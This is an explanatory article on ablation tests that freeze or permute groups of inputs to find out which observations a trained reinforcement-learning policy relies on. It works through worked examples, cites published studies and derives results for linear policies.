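# Freezing and permuting input groups to test what a reinforcement-learning policy relies on

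## Trained policies, input groups and replaced inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it later receives. Training produces a policy, a function that takes in a set of measurements and outputs an action. When the policy is a neural network, it is hard to tell directly from its weights which measurements matter to its choices.

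An experimenter can test which inputs a trained policy relies on by replacing some of them, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording how the policy's actions change. Freezing replaces the original values with a constant. Permuting replaces them with values that the same inputs took at another moment or in another run. The two methods can give widely different results.

### One controller, from observation to return

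Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated spacecraft that flies around another spacecraft and inspects 99 points on its surface. A point counts as inspected once the craft has it in view while the Sun lights it. Every ten seconds the controller receives an observation of eleven numbers: three for position, three for velocity, one for the count of points inspected so far, one for the Sun's angle, and three for a unit vector pointing towards the nearest cluster of uninspected points. The observation doesn't include which of the 99 points remain, so it gives only part of the environment's state.

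The controller outputs an action, which is a thrust of −0.1, 0 or 0.1 along each of three axes, so there are 27 possible actions. The policy, written π, maps observations to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard definitions, in which a deterministic policy gives one action for each input and a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action.

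An episode is one run, which starts from a random position and ends when the craft has inspected all 99 points, comes within 15 metres of its target, moves more than 800 metres away, or uses up 1,223 steps, about three and a half hours. Each newly inspected point adds 0.1 to the reward, fuel use subtracts a little at every step, and a collision subtracts 1. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, so it cannot exceed 9.9.

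A policy can also be trained by imitation, which fits the function to recorded demonstrations instead of using a reward. Many recent robot policies are trained this way. The replacement tests run the same way on reward-trained policies, imitation-trained policies and supervised models that only predict, but a finding about one kind is at best a hint about the others.

### Why inputs go in groups

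It makes more sense to test numbers that share a meaning together than to test all eleven one at a time. For example, three of the numbers form a unit vector pointing towards the uninspected points. Changing only the first would generally give a vector whose length is not one, so the policy would receive an input that the sensor could never produce.

Inputs can also be grouped by the sensor they come from, which can produce different groups from sorting them by meaning. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot on 64 input numbers and sorted them by meaning into nine groups, including joint position, joint velocity, foot position and foot contact. On the physical robot, motor encoders supply the joint positions and velocities, and the foot positions follow geometrically from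 the joint angles. Testing the effect of a broken encoder therefore requires replacing parts of several groups at once, while testing whether the policy uses speed as distinct from posture requires replacing those groups separately.

When two inputs are so correlated that they carry nearly the same information, replacing only one may change the policy's behavior very little, because the other is still available. Replacing both inputs measures their combined contribution. Yu and colleagues found that the inputs that mattered most when the robot righted itself after a fall were correlated, to varying degrees, with all the others.

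The choice of input groups determines what the test measures. The walking policies of Yu and colleagues also received a clock signal, two numbers that mark the current point in the stride, but the main ranking of nine groups left it out. When the team scored the clock alongside those groups, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any other group. The clock also correlates with foot contact, and Yu and colleagues suggest that its presence may explain why foot contact ranked low. The low ranking therefore applies to policies that receive a clock signal, and foot contact might matter more to a policy without one.

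### What the replacement changes

Write x_G for the values of the chosen group and x_rest for all other inputs. A replacement test compares

π(x_G, x_rest) with π(x′_G, x_rest),

where x′_G holds the new values. The weights of the policy are the same on both sides, and so are the other inputs. Any difference in output is an ablation effect, a term that also covers the change in return when the policy goes on to act on the replaced inputs.

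The comparison is causal, though in a narrow sense. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and distinguishes an object's true features from the values entered into the program. These are normally the same, but here the experimenter sets some of the entered values to x′_G. The experimenter can therefore attribute the change in output to the replacement without knowing how the true features influence one another. The paper considers supervised models, but this part of its argument holds for any function that a computer evaluates. Which replacement values to use is a separate and disputed question.

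Some procedures change a policy's weights but are equivalent to freezing an input. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from 47 patient measurements. One of his methods, feature pruning, sets every weight leading out of one input to zero. This has the same effect as freezing that input at zero, because the product of each weight and the input is zero in both cases.

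Replacing a policy's input is a different experiment from changing the world that the input describes. Suppose the spacecraft has inspected 10 points and the experimenter feeds the policy a count of 90. The count is now false, but the arrow still points to the nearest of many uninspected clusters, and 89 points can still earn reward. If the craft had really inspected 90 points, the arrow would probably point elsewhere and only nine points could still earn reward. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw this distinction for reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari games from the screen. The game generates the pixels from its internal state, and the network turns the pixels into an action. Painting over pixels leaves the state unchanged and can produce a picture that the game would never draw. Moving the bricks in the state makes the game draw the new picture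 itself, and also changes where the ball will bounce.

A simulator can separate changes to a policy's input from changes to the physical scene fairly precisely. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested imitation-trained robot policies by turning off the rendering of selected objects in one camera's image. The objects stayed on the table, the other camera still showed them, and the arm could still knock them over.

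An input's effect on a model's prediction does not in general match its effect on the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts more drownings when its input for ice-cream sales is raised, although ice cream does not cause drowning. They prove that an input has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, the inputs include every relevant variable, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. Few applications will meet all of these conditions. For a policy, a large ablation effect for velocity readings establishes that the policy's actions depend on those readings, but not that the task requires them.

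Retraining without an input group tests whether the task requires that group, because the new policy can learn to use the remaining inputs instead. Hamilton and colleagues trained controllers on all eight combinations of three extra sensors (count, Sun angle and arrow), with ten training runs for each. Controllers with only position and velocity completed the inspection in 83% of episodes, compared with 48% for controllers that also had all three sensors, but they used more than twice as much fuel and earned a lower return. The extra sensors are evidently unnecessary for completing the task, but these results don't establish whether a controller trained with them depends on them.

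Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured both the gain from training with an input and the loss from removing it, using robot policies that had learned from demonstrations to pick up a cube in simulation. With one type of image encoder, training with exact depth images raised success by 8.2 percentage points over training with colour alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. Blanking the trained policies' depth images lowered success by 43.1 points. Colour-only policies succeeded 47.9% of the time, so the depth policies must have fallen from about 56% to about 13%, far below the colour-only rate. They had come to rely heavily on depth, though they could largely have done without it. The kind of replacement matters too, since substituting depth images from another scene lowered success by only 9.2 points.

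A policy that learns from demonstrations need not depend on an input to the same degree as the demonstrator. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) trained models to predict the choices of simulated gamblers whose rule was known, then gave both the models and the gamblers someone else's reward history. When the gamblers' rule used rewards and included no habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice, the swap raised the true rule's prediction error by 2.067 nats (a unit of log-probability) and a fine-tuned language model's by 0.194, although the language model had predicted the original choices nearly as well as the true rule. Past choices already reflect past rewards, so a model can use the choices instead.

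### The tests and their measures

Freezing holds an input group at one value. That value can be a reference value, which is a constant the experimenter picks in advance, such as zero or the mean, or a past value, which is a reading from earlier in the same episode. Suh and colleagues tested both on camera images, using an all-black frame and a frame held from the start of the fault, but they use the word "freezing" only for the held frame. The blank depth image of Rasool and colleagues falls slightly outside the definition because it gives every pixel the median depth of the current frame, so the policy still receives one number about the scene.

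Permuting replaces a group's values with the same group's values from a donor, which is another time step or episode. Each replacement is a real sensor reading, but it was not recorded with the other inputs. Gross, for instance, shuffles one patient measurement across observations, keeps the other 46 in place, and measures how the choice of treatment changes.

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded observations, and its changed actions do not affect later observations. Xie's test is open-loop because the history always contains the gamblers' actual choices, whatever the model would have chosen after the swap. These tests need little computation and isolate single decisions.

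In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on the replaced inputs and the environment responds, so one altered action changes later observations. The test usually measures return or task success. Gross's patient model is small enough that he can compute the exact probability of survival under the pruned policy instead of sampling episodes. Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) uses the term "nuisance sensitivity" for cases where disturbing a sensor shifts a policy's action probabilities without changing its success rate.

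The flip rate is the share of decisions in which the chosen action changes after the replacement. It suits policies with a short list of actions, but it counts a slight change of thrust on one axis the same as a full reversal on all three. With a stochastic policy, the comparison should use the most probable action, because two random draws can differ even when the inputs are identical.

For continuous actions, the corresponding measure is the mean squared action change, the average over observations of ‖π(x′_G, x_rest) − π(x_G, x_rest)‖². Squaring gives large changes more weight, and the result depends on the units of the action. Some work omits the square. *PRISM* (2026) reports the mean distance, in radians, between a humanoid controller's original and altered joint targets over 512 saved observations, but it removes a product computed inside the network and leaves the observations unchanged.

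An attribution score is a number that gives the share of an input, or a group of inputs, in the policy's output. The importance percentages of Yu and colleagues are attribution scores that come from integrated gradients, a method that measures the policy's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual reading. Shapley values, another common choice, average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

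### A linear policy for comparison

A policy with two inputs is simple enough to work out by hand. Let x and z each stand for one input group, and let the policy choose a single continuous action

a = βx + γz,

with fixed weights β and γ. Over the observations that the policy meets in normal operation, x and z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ, so that the average of the product xz equals ρ. The weights belong to the policy. The correlation belongs to the observations, and so to the environment and to the policy's own earlier actions. Replacing the first group means computing βx′ + γz and comparing it with a, where x′ is either a constant or a value of x from a donor.

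## Freezing an input group

Freezing an input at a constant predates deep reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, trained a small supervised network to predict the credit ratings of 196 firms from ten financial ratios. They replaced each ratio in turn with its average over the firms and measured how much the network's squared error increased. Removing the two ratios that increased the error least when replaced gave the lowest estimated error on new firms.

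### Running the test

Moody and Utans could compare predictions with known ratings. There is usually no list of correct actions for a policy, so the experimenter compares the policy's actions after the freeze with its original actions.

1. Run the trained policy normally for a number of episodes and save the observations.
2. Choose the input group and the constant before looking at any effects. If the constant is a mean, compute it from the saved observations.
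3. Decide where in the code to write the constant. Many programs rescale observations before the network receives them, and a zero written before that step differs from a zero written after it.
4. For an open-loop test, pass each saved observation through the policy twice, once unchanged and once with the constant in place. Record the flip rate or the mean squared action change.
5. For a closed-loop test, start pairs of episodes from the same initial conditions and random seeds. Write the constant at every step in one episode of each pair, and compare the returns.

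A simple check on the code is to write each group's current value back into the observation, which should leave the actions unchanged.

### Choosing the constant

The counterfactual distribution of a frozen group is a point mass, with all the probability on a single value. Freezing removes the group's variation and its agreement with the other inputs. If the experimenter freezes the spacecraft's count of inspected points at 50, the count stays there while the craft circles its target and the arrow moves from one cluster to the next. Some information may survive, depending on the constant.

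Zero is the easiest constant to use, but it often represents a specific state. For example, a velocity of zero means the craft is at rest, and a count of zero means the inspection has just begun.

The mean preserves the group's typical level, but it can be a value that the sensor never produces. A foot-contact sensor that reads 0 or 1 might have a mean of 0.6, and the mean of many unit vectors pointing in different directions has a length much less than 1.

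Some inputs have a neutral code, a value that the designers use when there is nothing to report. This value usually appears many times in training, so it is less likely to cause strange behaviour. But it still means "nothing to report", which will be false at some of the steps where the experimenter inserts it.

Freezing an input group at the episode's first observation preserves information about how the episode began. The spacecraft starts from a random position, so a policy with frozen position readings still receives its true starting point. The point mass is at a different value in each episode. Freezing at the last observation before a chosen moment preserves more information, at least for a while, and imitates a sensor that has stopped updating.

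Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a value. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat one situation as another or give it a combination of values that never occurred in training. If freezing the spacecraft's count at zero changes many actions, the policy may have needed the true count, or it may be acting as though the inspection had just begun.

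To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that changes the model's output least on average. They prove that no replacement independent of the current input can have a smaller average effect. A random replacement's average effect is an average of the effects of constants, none of which has a smaller effect than the best constant. They conclude that any additional effect from using zero or the mean comes entirely from spoofing. They measured these effects for internal components of GPT-2-small, a language model, as it completed sentences with a person's name. For the median component, the best constant had 11.1% of the effect of zero and 33.0% of the effect of the mean.

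Those percentages may not apply to a policy's inputs, but the proof does. Suppose a policy brakes with force x², where x is a normally distributed velocity with mean 0 and variance 1. Freezing x at its mean stops the policy from ever braking and gives a mean squared action change of 3. Freezing x at 1 makes the policy always brake with its average force and gives a change of 2. So a third of the change measured by freezing x at its mean comes from the choice of constant.

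Finding the best constant requires a search, and Li and Janson use gradient descent starting from the mean. The best constant is also the wrong choice for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to know what happens when a broken sensor outputs zero should freeze the input at zero, because the false reading is part of the fault being tested.

### The effect in the linear policy

In the linear policy a = βx + γz, freezing x at a constant c changes the action by

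(βc + γz) − (βx + γz) = β(c − x).

The γz terms cancel, so neither γ nor the correlation ρ affects the result. Write μ for the mean of x and σ² for its variance, and split x − c into (x − μ) + (μ − c). The part x − μ averages zero, so the cross term disappears when the expression is squared and averaged. This leaves

mean squared action change = β²(σ² + (μ − c)²).

Here x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the change is β²(1 + c²). Freezing x at its mean gives β², the smallest change any constant can give. Freezing it at c = 3 gives 10β². The policy is the same, and nine-tenths of the larger change comes from the distance between the constant and the mean.

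The experimenter can separate these parts by also recording the average signed change in the action, which is β(c − μ). Its square is the part due to the distance between c and μ, and subtracting it from the mean squared change leaves β²σ². The experimenter can do the same subtraction with a nonlinear policy, but the remainder may still depend on c.

The effect of freezing two groups together doesn't generally equal the sum of their separate effects. Freezing both x and z at their means makes the action constant, so the mean squared change equals the variance of the action, β² + γ² + 2βγρ. With β = 1, γ = −1 and ρ = 0.9, freezing either group alone has an effect of 1, while freezing both has an effect of only 0.2. This is because βx and γz nearly cancel in normal operation, and freezing just one of them prevents the cancellation.

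### Past values and slow inputs

Suppose now that the experimenter holds x at the value it had k steps earlier. The action changes by β(x_{t−k} − x_t), where x_t is the current reading. Both readings have variance 1, and their correlation is r(k), the autocorrelation of x at a gap of k steps. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2r(k), so

mean squared action change = 2β²(1 − r(k)).

If r(k) = 0.99, the effect is 0.02β², one-fiftieth of the effect of freezing at the mean. Even when β is large, a slow input looks unimportant soon after the freeze because the held value is still nearly correct. In Li and Janson's terms, this is only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the current input.

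The table follows an input whose autocorrelation shrinks by 1% with each step, so that r(k) = 0.99^k.

| Steps since the held reading | Autocorrelation | Mean squared action change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.02β² |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.19β² |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.79β² |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.27β² |
| 300 | 0.049 | 1.90β² |

The effect passes β² after about 69 steps, when the autocorrelation falls below one half. It eventually approaches 2β², twice the effect of freezing at the mean, because the held reading and the current one then deviate from the mean independently. The effect averages 0.11β² over the first 10 steps and 1.14β² over the first 200 steps. Results for this kind of freeze are therefore hard to interpret without the time since the freeze began.

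Suh and colleagues found a similar delay in imitation-trained robot policies. After they froze the wrist camera, the median cosine similarity between the policies' movement commands and their normal commands was at least 0.99 over the first 20 steps, but between −0.10 and 0.07 over steps 50 to 79.

The formula assumes that the mean and variance of x stay constant throughout the episode. The spacecraft's count of inspected points breaks this assumption because it can only rise. If an input's mean drifts, the effect increases by β² times the square of the drift since the held reading. A count held at its first value would fall further behind the true count with each newly inspected point.

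### Cutting weights and the meaning of zero

Cutting the weights that lead out of an input, as in Gross's feature pruning, is equivalent to freezing that input at zero. Each unit j in the first layer computes

h_j = g(b_j + Σ_i W_ji x_i),

where W_ji is the weight from input i, b_j is a constant called the bias, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. Setting W_ji to zero for every j removes the same terms as setting x_i to zero. The equivalence fails if the input also reaches the network by another route, such as a connection that skips the first layer.

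Freezing input i at any constant c is the same as cutting its weights and adding W_ji c to each bias b_j. Cutting the weights without adjusting the biases sets the input to zero, which can cause problems because training fits the biases to the input's usual level. Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) explained this for a supervised network that forecast US industrial production, and they replaced each input with its average instead.

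The effect of setting an input to zero depends on whether this is done before or after normalisation. Normalisation commonly subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the first layer. Suppose a sensor has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. Setting its normalised input to zero, or setting its first-layer weights to zero, has the same effect as fixing the reading at 20. Setting the raw reading to zero gives a normalised input of −10, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. For a linear policy with weight β on the normalised input, the mean squared action change is β² if the input is set to zero after normalisation and 101β² if it is set to zero before.

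Utans and colleagues normalised their 48 candidate inputs to zero mean, so zero was the mean of each input. Moody and Utans had earlier scaled their financial ratios to run from 0 to 1, where zero would have been the lowest value. Some reinforcement-learning programs compute the mean during training, so it includes observations from early, unskilled behaviour and may differ from the mean under the finished policy.

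Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, cut the weights of one input in each of five simulated tasks. They trained the policies with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. As in Gross's sepsis study, the reported probabilities are exact. In a collision-avoidance task, removing an input labelled x lowered the probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. In a road-crossing task, removing a position input lowered the probability of crossing from 0.99 to 0.98.

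The fall to 0.25 shows that the actions depended on x, but deletion and spoofing could both have contributed. Gross and Spieker define their observations as lists of integers. If x is a coordinate fed to the network without rescaling, zero is a specific position, and the pruned policy acts as though x were always zero.

A taxi policy still completed two jobs with probability 1 without the passenger's horizontal location as input. Removing this information therefore didn't affect that outcome, but it may still have changed the actions the policy took along the way.

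### Policies with memory

Gross and Spieker's method covers only memoryless policies, whose actions depend on the current observation alone. A recurrent policy also carries an internal state from one step to the next, so readings from before a freeze can still affect its actions.

If a policy's memory keeps 95% of its old value at each step and adds 5% of the new reading, 36% of the value it held when a freeze began remains after twenty steps. A test that ends there would understate how much the policy relies on the sensor over longer periods.

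When freezing an input group of a recurrent policy, the experimenter can leave the policy's memory intact to measure the effect of losing new readings. To measure the effect of never having had the readings, the experimenter can instead put the constant into every observation from the start of the episode and let the policy rebuild its memory from those observations. An open-loop test must also feed the policy its observations in their original order, since isolated observations would leave the memory without its normal history.

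A frame-stacked policy has no internal state but receives the last few observations together. With a stack of four, the input at the first frozen step contains three real readings and one constant, and it doesn't contain four constants until the fourth step. If the inputs are positions, freezing them at the mean makes an object appear to jump and then stand still, while holding the last position makes it appear to stop at once. Successive positions normally give the policy information about speed, so either freeze removes that information too. Cutting weights gives the same result as a full freeze at zero only if the weights of all four copies are cut.

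Even a memoryless policy can receive a record of the past as an input. The sepsis policy that Gross examined takes 47 measurements, including the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. If an experimenter freezes the blood-pressure input halfway through an episode, that amount still reflects doses the policy chose using real blood-pressure readings.

### Neutral news scores in a trading policy

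In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) froze a group of inputs to share-trading policies at a neutral code. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a technology-heavy set of 30 large US stocks from 2013 to 2018, and tested them on prices from 2019 to 2023.

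A language model had scored news articles about each company from 1 to 5 for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. Each daily score is the average over articles from that day and the previous three, and a stock without news gets 3.0 on all four scales. Of the 421 numbers the policy receives each day, 120 are news scores, and the rest include prices, holdings and technical indicators. The freeze sets all 120 news scores to 3.0 without retraining the policy. The policy's trades still change its cash and holdings, but not the prices, which are historical.

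Freezing the scores at 3.0 changes few of them, because only about 14.8% of stock-days have a different score. On an average day, the freeze alters the scores of four or five of the 30 stocks. Four stocks, including Microsoft and Meta, score 3.0 throughout the test period. If a linear policy acted on one of these scores, the mean squared action change over all stock-days would be about one-seventh of the change on stock-days with news. An average over all steps can therefore hide a strong response to an input that is usually neutral.

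For one trained policy, the portfolio gained 190.4% over the five years with the genuine scores and 196.8% with all of them frozen at neutral values. Buying equal amounts of all 30 stocks and holding them would have gained 243.6%. Freezing only the confidence scores lowered the policy's gain to 185.1%, and freezing only expected volatility lowered it to 186.6%. Freezing only sentiment or only risk raised it very slightly. These four changes add up to a loss of about 8 percentage points, but freezing all the scores together raised the gain by about 6.

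These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Yerra and Allam trained 21 policies from different random seeds and tested each with and without the news scores:

| News scores | Mean gain ± standard deviation | Mean Sharpe ratio ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 195.04% ± 44.18 | 0.920 ± 0.096 |
| All set to 3.0 | 190.93% ± 42.57 | 0.907 ± 0.094 |

The Sharpe ratio measures gain relative to volatility. On average the genuine scores helped a little, the opposite of the single-policy result. A Wilcoxon test, which compares the two results for each seed, gave p-values of about 0.25 to 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance. Yerra and Allam attribute the single-policy reversal to noise. Their discussion puts the spread between seeds at 17 points, although their table gives 44.18. The 6.3-point reversal is smaller than either figure. It would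 be better to compare it with the spread of the 21 paired differences, because a policy that trades well with the news scores may also trade well without them.

Similar gains don't show that the policies ignored the news, because different trades can earn similar amounts. Measuring the mean squared action change on days with news would test this more directly.

Yerra and Allam warn that masking inputs at test time is "not a replacement for retraining-based causal attribution". The warning holds because a policy retrained without the news scores could learn to make more use of prices and technical indicators. One reason they give for it is doubtful. They say the freeze disrupts the value function, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, but PPO normally uses that function only during training and chooses its trades with the policy network.

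## Permuting an input group

A permuted group keeps varying, unlike a frozen one. The spacecraft's count of inspected points might read 12, then 85, then 40 on three consecutive steps, while its position readings and the arrow stay correct.

### Running the test

1. Run the trained policy normally and save every observation, with its episode and step number.
2. Choose a rule for picking donors, such as "any step of any other episode".
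3. For each saved observation, copy the whole input group from its donor and leave the other inputs alone.
4. Pass the altered observation through the policy and compare the action with the original one, using the flip rate or the mean squared action change.
5. Repeat with new donors and average the results.

The method comes from statistics, where *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced it for a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data and is tested on the rows outside that sample. The procedure shuffles one input's values among those rows, measures how much the tree's error rises, and averages the rise over all trees (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014, *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*).

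Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any prediction model. They take two independent observations, A and B, and give the model the tested inputs from A and everything else from B. Their measure, model reliance, is

model reliance = expected error with the tested inputs from A ÷ expected error with all inputs from B.

A value of 2 means scrambling the inputs doubles the error, and a value of 1 means scrambling doesn't change it. Values below 1 are possible because a model that treats an input as raising the outcome, when the input actually lowers it, may predict better with scrambled values than with true ones.

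This ratio is undefined when the policy's original actions serve as the reference, because the original error is then zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference instead of a ratio. With squared error, that difference is the mean squared change in the actions.

A random shuffle leaves, on average, one observation with its own value, so with n observations the measured effect is on average (n − 1)/n of its true size. To avoid this, Fisher and colleagues average over every pair of different observations, which for 1,000 observations means running the model 999,000 times. Their faster alternative splits the data into halves and swaps the tested inputs between them, which takes only 1,000 runs. Both estimates are unbiased if the observations are independent.

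The steps of an episode are not independent. Suppose the data come from 20 equally long episodes, and the input group is a goal that stays fixed within each episode. If donors come from the whole data set, one in 20 comes from the same episode and changes nothing, so the effect is 5% too small even with thousands of observations. Taking donors only from other episodes solves this. Repeating the shuffle doesn't add episodes, so the spread between shuffles understates the uncertainty. Resampling whole episodes estimates that uncertainty better.

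### What the policy receives

The values of a permuted group follow its marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of the group taken by itself. The counterfactual distribution is

p(x_G) × p(x_rest),

where p(x_G) is the marginal distribution of the group and p(x_rest) that of the other inputs. A foot-contact sensor that reads 1 on 60% of steps still reads 1 on 60% of steps after permutation, and never 0.6. But the new reading is independent of the other inputs, so it can contradict them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of shuffled records that contain retired children.

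Permutation removes true information and also inserts false information. In the share-trading data, about 14.8% of stock-days had a news score other than the neutral 3.0. If the scores were shuffled across all stock-days, about 13% of all stock-days would have a non-neutral score despite having had no news.

The marginal distribution also depends on which observations the experimenter collects. For his sepsis study, Gross used an existing benchmark that groups patient conditions into 716 states, and ranked the 47 measurements separately in each state. The amount of fluid given over the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of states. Each state counts equally in that figure, although patients pass through some far more often than others. Shuffling values across states would also draw replacements from a different distribution than shuffling them across the steps of simulated treatments.

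The same measurement ranked first when Gross cut input weights, and he suspects that the policy adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The permutation result doesn't establish this, because many of the other 46 measurements describe the same failing organs. When any one of them is shuffled, the policy can still get similar information from the rest. Shuffling all the measurements of organ function together would be a fairer test. The previous dose may also carry information about how ill the patient is.

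### Permutation in the linear policy

For the policy a = βx + γz, replacing x with a donor's value x′ changes the action by β(x′ − x). The donor's value is independent of x and also has variance 1, so the variance of x′ − x is 1 + 1 = 2. Both values have the same mean, which gives

mean squared action change = 2β².

If x has variance σ², the effect of permuting it is 2β²σ². This is twice the effect of freezing x at its mean, and the same as the effect of holding a reading so old that it no longer correlates with the current one.

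Neither γ nor the correlation ρ appears in the result, because the policy adds its two terms. If the policy multiplies its inputs instead, so that a = xz, the result depends on ρ. For normally distributed inputs, permuting x then gives a mean squared action change of 2 + 2ρ², which is 3.62 when ρ = 0.9 and 2 when the inputs are uncorrelated.

Gregorutti and colleagues prove a more general version for supervised models. Suppose the true relationship is the sum of a function of the tested group and a function of the remaining inputs, and the model has learned it exactly. Permuting the group then raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of the group's function.

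### Moving a group's columns together

All the columns of an input group must come from the same donor. Otherwise the three numbers of the spacecraft's arrow, for example, would generally no longer form a unit vector.

Suppose a policy's action is the difference between two readings, a = x₁ − x₂. Each reading has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the action is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the action normally varies little.

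With joint permutation, both readings come from one donor. The new action is independent of the old one and has the same variance, so

mean squared action change = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

With separate permutation, x₁ and x₂ come from different donors and are no longer correlated. Their difference now has variance 2, so

mean squared action change = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2.

Permuting x₁ and x₂ separately produces an effect five and a half times as large as permuting them together, and the additional 1.8 comes entirely from breaking the link between them. Separate permutation gives the difference between x₁ and x₂ ten times its normal variance, so a test meant to measure reliance on the group would instead measure how the policy responds to inputs it has rarely received.

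Gregorutti and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to every column in a group. They also show why adding up single-input effects can misstate the group's effect. Permuting x₁ and x₂ separately gives an effect of 2 each, for a sum of 4, which is ten times the joint effect. The sum equals the joint effect when the model adds up a function of each input and the inputs in the group are independent.

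Larger groups tend to have larger effects because they contain more inputs. Gregorutti and colleagues divide by the number of inputs when they compare groups of different sizes. This penalty on size makes sense for them because they want to select a short list of predictors. The same penalty can mislead when applied to a policy, since adding an unused input to a one-input group would halve the group's score without changing any of the policy's actions.

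Another test permutes every input outside the group. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) describes this as a way to measure what a group contributes by itself. In the linear policy, keeping x and permuting z gives an effect of 2γ². A small effect means that x alone nearly determines the action.

### Choosing donors from episodes

A policy's observations have a time order, unlike the rows in a table of unrelated patients. The choice of donor determines how much of that order remains in the permuted group.

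| Donor | What the permuted group retains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Another step of the same episode | The episode's own set of values, including its average | Time order, and agreement with the other inputs |
| The same step of another episode, with a new donor at each step | The values typical of that stage of an episode | Smooth change from step to step, and anything particular to this episode |
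| Blocks of consecutive steps | Short-term changes within each block | Continuity where blocks meet, and trends longer than a block |
| One other episode throughout | The group's whole history, in order | Agreement with the other inputs |

Shuffling within an episode can't reveal reliance on anything that stays constant during it. Suppose a share s of the variance of x comes from differences between episode averages. In the linear policy with long episodes, shuffling within each episode has an effect of 2β²(1 − s), which is 0.8β² when s is 0.6. If x is a goal that stays fixed during each episode, s is 1 and the effect is zero, however closely the policy follows the goal.

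Taking donors from the same step of other episodes can also hide reliance on an input, but only on the part that the step number predicts. The spacecraft's count of inspected points rises in every episode, so a donor from step 400 will often have a count close to the true one. If the step number accounts for a share m of the variance of x, the effect is 2β²(1 − m). This method suits an experimenter who wants to know whether the policy uses the count beyond what the elapsed time implies. When episodes differ in length, only long ones can supply donors for late steps, and those may be the episodes that went badly.

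Permuting blocks of steps is a compromise. *TsSHAP* (2023), which explains supervised forecasting models, perturbs a time series by separating out its slow trend with a moving average, resampling the remainder in blocks, and adding the trend back. The same approach would keep the spacecraft's count rising while altering its short-term changes. Each join between blocks still produces a jump. If the blocks are 50 steps long and the policy receives the last four readings, about 6% of its inputs span a join.

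For a memoryless policy in an open-loop test, using one donor episode throughout has the same expected effect as drawing a new donor episode at each step, provided the step numbers match. Each decision depends on a single observation, so the order of the donors makes no difference. However, using one donor makes the estimate noisier, because steps within an episode resemble each other.

The two schemes give different results when a policy combines readings over time. Suppose a policy responds to the latest change in an input, a = β(x_t − x_{t−1}), where the readings have a variance of 1 and successive readings have a correlation of 0.99. The change normally has a variance of 0.02. With a new, unrelated donor at each step, the change has a variance of 2, and the mean squared action change is 2.02β². With one donor episode throughout, the mean squared action change is only 0.04β². The larger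 figure mostly reflects jumps that no real sensor would produce. If the policy is frame-stacked, moving the whole stack from one donor step also keeps the readings consistent, for the same reason that a group's columns must move together.

In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) apply several of these replacements to supervised models that make predictions from time series. To measure an input's overall importance, they swap its entire series for that of another case. They then swap shorter stretches to find out which period matters, and shuffle the values within that period to test whether their order matters. They caution that replacing only part of an important stretch can inflate its score, because this breaks correlations among the stretch's values.

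*Towards Social & Engaging Peer Learning* (2020) also shuffled inputs along the time axis, for networks that predict children's disengagement. Shuffling leaves each series' mean and standard deviation unchanged, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the networks relied on the order of the values. However, a policy with memory can also act strangely just because the shuffled series changes more abruptly than any series in training.

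Sood and Craven compute a p-value for each test by counting the shuffles whose error is no greater than the original error, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The p-value is uninformative when error is measured against the policy's own actions, because the original error is then zero and any input that affects the actions at all will normally get the smallest possible p-value. A significance test for a policy therefore needs an outside measure, such as return.

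### Random sensor values in simulated walking

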